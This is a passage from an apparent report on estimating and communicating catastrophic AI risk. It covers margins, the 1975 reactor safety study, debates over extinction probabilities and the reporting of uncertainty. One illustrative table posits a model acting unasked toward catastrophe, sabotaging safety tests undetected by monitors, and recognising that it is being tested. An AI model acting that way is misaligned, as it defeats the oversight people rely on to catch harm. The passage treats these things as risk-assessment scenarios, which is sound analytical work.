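| A factor of 5 of the truth | 14 | 42 |
| A factor of 10 of the truth | 44 | 210 |

With a margin of 14, the developer's estimate would have to be 1 in 14,000 or lower, so its model fails. Large margins also cause many acceptable models to fail. A model whose true risk is a fifth of the threshold would fail about three quarters of the time if the typical error was a factor of five and the margin was 14. If better evidence reduced the typical error to a factor of two, the regulator could use a margin of 3, and the same model would fail only about a quarter of the time. A margin that depends on the quality of the evidence therefore gives developers a reason to improve their evidence.

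The EU Code of Practice requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often leave it out when they apply their thresholds. A reader should also check that nobody has added the margin twice. For example, a team using the method of Wisakanto and colleagues already reports its highest estimate, so a regulator who then applied the full margin from the table would be stricter than intended.

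*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends larger margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Some regulators also lower the permitted probability of an accident faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower, for one that kills a hundred.

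A regulator can also set two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This suits imprecise estimates because the operator's duty can be the same across a wide range, such as 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000, which spans a factor of 25. Critics say, with some justification, that "grossly disproportionate" is vague.

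### How much risk companies say they accept

A margin is useful only if there is a number to apply it to. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that no company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or explained how it had decided what to tolerate. Most scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision.

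OpenAI and xAI specify how severe a harm must be to concern them, but neither states how probable it would have to be before the company held back a model. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For deliberate misuse, xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could publish OpenAI's definition whether it tolerated a 1 in 100 chance of such harm each year or a 1 in a million chance.

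No company committed to a measurable standard for safeguards either, such as "attackers get past our filters in fewer than 1% of attempts". OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to judge their risks relative to what competitors were doing. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company had released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, all of them could end up behaving recklessly.

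Stelling and colleagues assessed only published frameworks, so some companies may have limits they haven't published. They also used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, customers and regulators usually can't compare an estimated risk with the developer's own limit, so they will need to choose a limit themselves.

### The reactor safety study

In the 1970s, American regulators had to decide what to do with very uncertain risk estimates. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend a law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

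There had been too few accidents to calculate the risks by counting them, so the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", as the NRC wrote in the executive summary. Rasmussen's team combined event trees, which follow a fault forward through the safety systems that might fail to stop it, with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the parts or people that could cause it. The team estimated the probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected few meltdowns to kill anyone outside the plant.

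In its press release, the NRC told the public that someone living near a reactor had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in an accident there. No model can justify much confidence in a number that small. Suppose the analysts were 99.9% sure they had included every important kind of accident, but the yearly risk would be one in a million if they had missed one. That 0.1% doubt alone adds a yearly risk of one in a billion, five times the published figure.

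Critics attacked the study, and Morris Udall, chair of the responsible House committee, complained in particular about the executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the meltdown probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error range was too narrow.

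Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look too safe. Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the team couldn't put a number on operators' ability to improvise during an accident, so it gave operators no credit for it. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them.

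Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the review. In a policy statement sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study to compare designs or rank types of accident as long as they considered the reviewers' criticisms, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on its probabilities.

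News coverage missed this distinction. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* said that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. In reply to a letter, the NRC insisted that it had not withdrawn its support. But a later head of reactor regulation recalled "a chilling effect" on the NRC's own staff, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

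Ten weeks after the statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The NRC had the most useful part of the study for more than three years and did too little with it.

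The accident restored the study's reputation, and the NRC began to set numerical safety goals, publishing a trial version in 1983 and a final one in 1986. Under the final goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, which came to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC uses these goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

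The most useful lesson for AI is that an assessment can rank the causes of risk soundly even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. A developer that can't say whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 may still learn that stolen credentials add more to the risk than clever jailbreaks, and spend its money accordingly. The NRC's 1979 rules would be a sensible starting point for anyone using such an estimate.

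The history does not show that the same method will work for AI. Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the pumps and valves in a reactor, and the physics didn't change while they worked. AI assessors have few such records, the models change within months, and attackers adapt to defences. Three Mile Island also didn't confirm the study's numbers. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by that point.

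People also remember this study partly because a later accident vindicated it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that this outcome makes the history seem inevitable when it wasn't. If that accident had started with an earthquake, as the Fukushima meltdown did in 2011, people might now cite the study as an example of what risk models miss.

### Should rough probabilities guide public policy?

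The probability that AI will cause human extinction is much harder to estimate than that of a reactor meltdown, where engineers at least agreed on what a meltdown was. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

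Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to count, as car insurers do, and no reliable theory to calculate from. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by using physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. People's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

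A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimate of a very unlikely risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two perfect forecasters who differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

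Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and citing forecasters' estimate of 3% doesn't provide one. The authors want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

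*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has a stake in the question. One argument in the paper is that people who state probabilities can be held to account, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasts of AI progress, which can be checked within a year or two. It is much weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them after an extinction.

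A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid the question of how high the risk is. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they have no more past cases to base it on than anyone else.

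The test from the start of this section removes part of the disagreement. A policy with a break-even probability of 0.1%, such as a light duty to report incidents, is worth adopting on either group's median estimate. A policy with a break-even probability of 1% is worth adopting on the AI experts' median but not on the other group's. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts aren't a sufficient basis for the decision, and legislators would need stronger evidence or a less burdensome policy.

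Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk is better in principle than a limit on an AI system's capabilities, because it concerns the harm itself. But they accept that AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a decision. They recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, model how harm might come about, and use that model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. The company then tests for that capability, which is much easier to measure than the risk. It can also respond to a high risk estimate by warning the board or running more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

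A company that decides what risk is acceptable before it has a finished model to sell is less likely to talk itself into a convenient answer. But turning a risk estimate into a capability threshold makes the error in the estimate harder to see without removing it. A company should therefore publish the estimate behind each threshold, with its range.

Decisions are also difficult because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even in older industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. That 100,000-fold gap is wider than most of the ranges that AI assessors admit are imprecise. Better science won't narrow the gap, because it reflects what different societies are willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally set the limits for AI, because companies don't bear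 most of the harm.

### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

Wisakanto and colleagues hold that for catastrophes, the size and plausibility of the harm matter more than a precise probability. This is good advice on what to investigate, because a plausible route to a million deaths deserves attention before anyone knows whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. But the advice needs a limit when it is used to justify spending money or banning products, because almost any story can seem plausible to someone.

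Expected value makes the problem worse. Suppose a campaigner claims that a project has a one in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ future lives. The expected benefit is a million lives, so the project beats a vaccination programme that would certainly save 100,000. If a critic shows that the probability is a thousand times smaller, the campaigner can restore the expected benefit by imagining a future with a thousand times more people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They think it strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

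When a stated probability is very small, a decision-maker can ask what evidence distinguishes it from one a thousand times smaller, and whether the proposed action might cause a vast harm with a similar probability. If nobody can answer either question, the calculation gives no reason to act. These questions are more useful than a rule of ignoring every probability below some floor, such as one in a billion, because under that rule an assessor could exclude a risk by dividing it into a hundred narrower scenarios, each below the floor.

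A probability can be small and still be credible. Aircraft designers in the United States must keep the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing below one in a billion per flight-hour, and they can support that figure with tests of parts and a long record of flights. The medians of 3% and 0.38% aren't tiny, so dismissing them as Pascal's wager is a mistake. Their weakness is that the evidence for them is thin.

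### Events nobody has imagined

All of these methods start from a list of possible harms. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that nobody can complete the list. An assessor can use a wide range when the probability of a harm is unknown, but only if someone has thought of that harm.

Under one proposal, a group would regularly write detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. The two groups should be independent, presumably because people tend to find stories they wrote themselves convincing.

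The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like this has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for them to estimate the losses.

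Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In their basic model, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each event, so the expected yearly loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose AI-related outages happen once in ten years and cost €50 million each, while an imagined attack on a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost €20 billion. The outages add €5 million to the expected yearly loss and the attack adds €20 million. An insurer that looked only at past events would miss four fifths of the expected yearly loss.

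The proposal could also calm exaggerated fears, since some frightening scenarios will look very unlikely once someone has to spell out each step. Its support so far is a mathematical model and the comparison with terrorism insurance. Underwriters have no more data on AI catastrophes than other experts do. The third category will never be empty, so a company that has priced fifty scenarios should still treat its total as too low. It should also give some preference to safeguards that don't depend on guessing the right scenario, such as being able to shut a model down within a minute.

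## Reporting uncertainty to the people who decide

A company can check whether its best choice changes within a range of estimates only if the assessors report the range. Often they describe the risk in words instead. In the pilot risk report of October 2025, Anthropic's researchers concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. One reader might take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and neither could tell from the phrase which was closer to what the researchers meant.

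### What a usable statement contains

The table gives a version of that conclusion that someone could act on. All its numbers and dates are illustrative, and none come from Anthropic.

| What the reader needs | The conclusion, rewritten with illustrative numbers |
|---|---|
| The event | A Claude model does something that nobody asked for, and this is a substantial cause of an event that kills more than 1,000 people |
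| The time period | The model acts between November 2025 and October 2026, and the deaths follow within five years |
| The range | The probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500 |
| What the range covers | It runs from the lowest to the highest estimate of eight assessors, and leaves out pathways that none of them thought of |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low, because most of the evidence comes from tests that the models may have recognised |
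| The assumption that matters most | Anthropic's monitors would notice a model sabotaging safety tests. If they wouldn't, the top of the range is 1 in 50 |
| What would change the estimate | It will go up if an outside team gets more than 5% of planted sabotage attempts past the monitors |

A board that has set a limit of 1 in 1,000 can now see that the limit lies inside the range, and that it should probably pay for a test of the monitors before doing anything else. The phrase "very low" would not have shown the board this, although a range spanning a factor of 200 may look embarrassing next to it.

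Anthropic's researchers may have avoided numbers because they didn't trust any they could give. They could still have filled in most of the table, since only the range and the two figures that depend on it require a probability.

The time period is easy to leave out, but it changes the result a great deal. A yearly risk of 1 in 200 adds up to about 5% over ten years. The event needs to be defined just as carefully. In Barrett and colleagues' example safety case, the main claim is that an AI system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They want the executive who reads it to get a definition of "unacceptable", such as a stated probability of losing more than a stated number of billions.

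The last two rows follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, a rule for US intelligence analysts from ODNI, the office that oversees their agencies. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgement. They must also tell readers whether the judgement differs from the last one they published, which would help a customer who receives a new risk report every few months.

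### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that the event happens, and confidence is a judgement of how good the evidence is, so "low" in the confidence row doesn't mean that the harm is improbable. Suppose two suppliers each report a 2% chance of a data leak this year. One counted ten leaks in a year among 500 similar customers, and the other asked its chief engineer for a guess. A month of research could easily change the engineer's 2% to 10%, but would probably leave the other figure about the same. A buyer who can wait a month should therefore treat the two reports differently.

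The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and its degree of agreement, and readers should not interpret the level as a probability. Likelihood has seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%).

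IPCC authors report uncertainty according to how much they know. They should have high confidence before they give the likelihood of an event. If they know only the order of magnitude of a quantity, or only whether it will rise or fall, they give a level of confidence where they can. If they know less than that, they describe the evidence and the agreement. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

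Applied strictly to AI, these rules would remove the likelihood from nearly every estimate of catastrophic risk. That would be honest, but the executive would still have to decide, and would probably rely on a private guess based on even less evidence. ICD 203 is more permissive and lets analysts report a likelihood in which they have low confidence, as long as they state the likelihood and the confidence in separate sentences, because readers easily confuse "low confidence" with "unlikely". This convention seems to suit AI better, provided that the sentence about confidence gives the reason for it.

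American analysts learned from a serious mistake why they should explain their confidence. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong, and NIU, the US government's National Intelligence University, counts it among the estimates that stated confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts express uncertainty properly.

Another IPCC rule would improve many AI reports. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to judge the two separately. An assessor might think it improbable that a model has hidden aims, but very probable that current tests would miss them if it did. A report that combines these judgements into "low risk" leaves out the second, which the developer needs in order to know what to fix.

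Neither scale works for rare catastrophes without changes. A 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and the bottom category in ICD 203 goes no lower than 1%. The likelihood bands of Wisakanto and colleagues go far lower. The IPCC and ICD 203 scales also contradict each other. An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, also notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their scale inconsistently and that the distinctions within it remain unclear.

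### How readers understand probability words

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

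Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, measured how 223 volunteers at an American university interpreted words for probability. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each word.

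| Phrase | What the IPCC meant | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Including numbers in the sentence helped, but 41% of readings still fell outside the official range, down from 53%. Some of the confusion may come from the test itself, because several sentences contained double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

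The result holds well beyond one campus. Budescu, Por and colleagues ran the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Budescu (2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the authors intended, and including numbers in the sentence helped.

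A table of definitions at the back of a report helps much less than putting the numerical range beside each phrase. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 scale on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, against 32% when they got no definitions. Making readers click or hover to see the definitions didn't substantially improve agreement with the standard.

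Another remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based their ranges on how American readers used the words, so that "very unlikely" covers anything up to 15%. They checked these ranges against British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences. Between 41% and 50% of the readings fell within the new ranges, compared with about a quarter for the official ones. Since at least half the readings fell outside even the ranges fitted to ordinary usage, the result supports printing numbers more than it supports refining the definitions.

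Ho and colleagues built a second scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones, who understood it better than the official American and British scales. Those two official scales differed on every phrase. Analysts write assessments more often than they act on them, so this is only indirect evidence about executives and regulators.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

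Assessors sometimes leave out a range because they fear readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group got a single figure. A second group also got a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed. A third group got the figure with a warning that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could easily be due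 to chance.

Across the four online experiments, adding a range to a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding a verbal warning about uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 with a warning. On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

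Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The sample was large enough to detect a small drop in trust in the number, 0.15 points out of seven, when it came with a range. The drop was 0.26 points with a verbal warning, which also slightly reduced trust in the source. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about current deaths or a forecast of deaths, and a range caused no detectable loss of trust in either. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a forecast of Covid deaths as a range trusted scientists less.

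Giving a range seems to damage an assessor's credibility less than people fear, but Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. Assessors should give the range rather than just say that the estimate is uncertain. In the experiments, the word "estimated" alone had no effect because readers didn't register any uncertainty.

Most of the ranges in these texts were narrow, and the widest, for a fall in unemployment, spanned a factor of about 13. Ranges in AI risk reports can be much wider. This could matter because Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers of a risk report may notice that it gives a range without noticing that the range spans a factor of 200. An assessor can help by stating the consequence in words: "This range includes our limit, so we can't say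 whether the model meets it."

The participants were also members of the public who had no decision to make. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with AI risk reports, or with the executives and regulators who act on them. Ziosi and colleagues left communication and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep it manageable. Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials with the intended audience, and say the people who designed the report should stay out of the feedback rounds.

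Such a trial should measure decisions as well as trust, because lower trust is the right response to learning that a number is shaky. The organisers could give 300 risk managers the same assessment in different formats, then ask whether they would buy a safeguard at each of several prices. A good format would lead them to buy when the whole range favours buying, decline when none of it does, and ask for more evidence when only part of it does.

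### Choosing a format

The EU Code of Practice lets developers express a risk in most of these formats.

| Format | Good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Comparing a risk with a limit | How far off the number could be |
| Range | Showing whether the limit lies inside it | Which part is most plausible |
| Distribution, drawn as a curve | Reading off the chance of exceeding any limit | The assumptions that gave the curve its shape |
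| Band | Sorting hundreds of scenarios quickly | Differences within a band |
| Risk matrix | Starting a discussion about likelihood and severity | The true order of the risks |
| Coloured grade | Telling a busy reader where to look first | Both numbers, and who chose the boundaries |
| Diagram of the argument | Finding the weakest support for a claim | The size of the risk |

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a grade or colour. Suppose a bank's matrix counts a yearly probability of 1–10% as medium and anything above 10% as high, and counts losses of $1 million to $10 million as medium. Chatbot mistakes have an 11% chance of costing $1.1 million, so they are high on likelihood and medium on severity. A data leak has a 9% chance of costing $9 million, so it is medium on both. Chatbot mistakes therefore rank above the leak, although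 their expected loss is $121,000 and the leak's is $810,000.

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than chance when the likely harms are small and the severe harms are rare. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high above 0.5. The size of a risk is their product. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, and its size is 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a higher grade because its likelihood is high, but its size is only 0.035. Every risk with the higher grade here is smaller than every risk with the lower one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

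AI harms probably follow a milder version of this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and catastrophes are rare. A matrix can still help lawyers and engineers discuss the same list. But anyone who uses it to divide a budget should ask for the estimates behind each cell and multiply them.

Reporting a probability as a band or grade also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into coarser categories, including the seven that American intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so even the difference between 60% and 70% contained information. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

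Wisakanto and colleagues argue the opposite for rare, unprecedented harms. Without failure records, they say, assessors should estimate the order of magnitude rather than claim a precise probability. The tournament results don't refute this, because the forecasters could learn from their mistakes as questions were resolved during the tournament, while assessors of AI catastrophes get no such feedback.

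Reporting only a band loses more information when the underlying estimate is more accurate. Suppose a reader sees a tenfold band and assumes the middle of it. If the team's estimates are typically off by a factor of five, the typical error grows to a factor of about 5.7, which hardly matters. If they are typically off by a factor of only 1.5, the error grows to about 2.2, and the reader loses much of what the team knew. Bands are therefore reasonable for rough estimates of catastrophe, but they discard too much information about a bank's fraud losses, where there are years of records.

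Even for rough estimates, though, the argument against false precision supports ranges as much as fixed bands. An assessor who thinks the risk is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300 can report that range. Converting it to a scale with a boundary at 1 in 1,000 is no more honest, and readers can no longer tell what the original range was. Bands are best used to sort a long list of scenarios, with the original range kept beside each one that might affect a decision.

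For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram that shows separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement of outside reviewers and the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. A single coloured grade might have hidden that low rating. They also favour probability curves, but acknowledge that they couldn't produce one from their own analysis. Readers should be careful with such curves, because one based on three people's guesses looks as scientific as one based on 10,000 incidents.

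### Accurate reports that mislead

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead its reader, for example by giving a range that leaves out model error. Suppose an assessor runs a simulation and reports a 90% range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The simulation varied the inputs but always assumed the same four steps to an attack, so the "90%" holds only if attackers follow those steps. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, and ask authors to estimate its role whenever they give a range. A reader can ask whether the assessors tried a second model and how much the estimate changed.

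Reporting a median without its tail is just as misleading. An insurer told only that the median yearly loss is $2 million might set its premium at $5 million, even if a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss adds $50 million to the expected loss. IPCC authors are supposed to report the tails, with numbers if possible and in words if not. For an AI report, a reasonable minimum is to give the value that 5% of outcomes would exceed.

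The definition of a grade can change while its name stays the same. The IPCC's guidance for its 2007 report defined each level of confidence numerically. Its 2010 guidance kept the same words but dropped the numbers, so "high confidence" doesn't mean the same thing in reports written under the two sets of guidance. The IPCC announced the change in an annex, but someone comparing only the summaries would miss it. If a developer rated a model "low" last year and its successor "low" this year, a customer should check that both ratings used the same definition. If they didn't, the developer should grade the old model again under the new definition and publish both results.

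Wording also affects how people react to a risk, so a 10% chance of harm and a 90% chance of no harm can lead to different decisions. Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance of harm, because stating the chance of no harm may encourage people to take more risk. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both. Giving both seems fairer, since an assessor's job is to inform the decision, not push it toward caution.

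The most common problem is probably that the caveats are in the report but not in the summary. The American reactor safety study of 1975 ran into trouble largely because of its executive summary, and few executives today will read 186 pages on a model's risks. Barrett and colleagues accept that some readers need a safety case on a single page, but insist that it stay faithful to the full argument. A developer can easily check this before publication by giving the summary to a colleague who hasn't seen the report and asking for the estimate's range, its weakest assumption and what would change it. If the colleague can't answer, the summary is missing information the board needs.

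## Comparing past assessments with what happened

A board that knows an estimate's range and the period it covers can later compare the estimate with events. An assessor with a good record deserves more trust, but judging that record takes care, because a forecast of 10% isn't wrong just because the event happened.

The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. For example, two assessors might each estimate the chance of a data leak for the same 100 chatbots, ten of which then leak data. The first assessor gave every chatbot 10%. The second gave 50% to 20 of them, including the ten that leaked, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.05, because only the second distinguished the riskier chatbots from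 the safer ones.

The Brier score is nearly useless for comparing forecasts of rare harms. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores almost exactly zero. If one does happen, they score 0.98 and 0.9998. The forecasts differ by a factor of 100 but get nearly the same score either way. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would clearly distinguish them after a catastrophe but hardly at all before one.

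### How long rare harms take to test

If a harm has a yearly probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. The hospital's trial of 300 discharge summaries used the same rule. Showing that a yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 system-years without an event, such as 1,000 organisations running a system for 30 years. If one event happens in that time, it takes about 47,000 system-years.

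No AI model will stay in use unchanged for 30 years. If 1,000 hospitals run the same model, one flaw could affect all of them on the same day, so they are not 1,000 independent trials.

Pooling forecasts about different harms makes them only a little easier to check against what happened. If someone makes 300 independent forecasts of 1% and the forecasts are accurate, about three of the events should occur, but there is about a 5% chance that none will (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Seeing none would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that the forecaster was too pessimistic.

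An accident is much more informative than years without one. Suppose one assessor puts a yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A century without an accident shifts the odds towards the second assessor by a factor of only 2.7, while one accident shifts them towards the first by a factor of 100. Readers can still overreact to an accident. If 1,000 unrelated systems each had a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one accident in any given year, and the assessors of the system that failed would look incompetent even though their estimate was right. One accident is also too little data to estimate a rate precisely, which is why Three Mile Island didn't confirm the numbers in the 1975 reactor study.

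Nobody has compared SaferAI's cyberattack models with actual attacks. People who rely on such estimates can't wait for centuries of data, but they can test parts of an estimate sooner by scoring forecasts of intermediate steps, applying the method to past cases, comparing predicted with observed incidents, and recording near misses.

### Scoring the steps on the way to a harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

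The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked what the risk would be if, by early 2026, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median estimate rose to 1.5%. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

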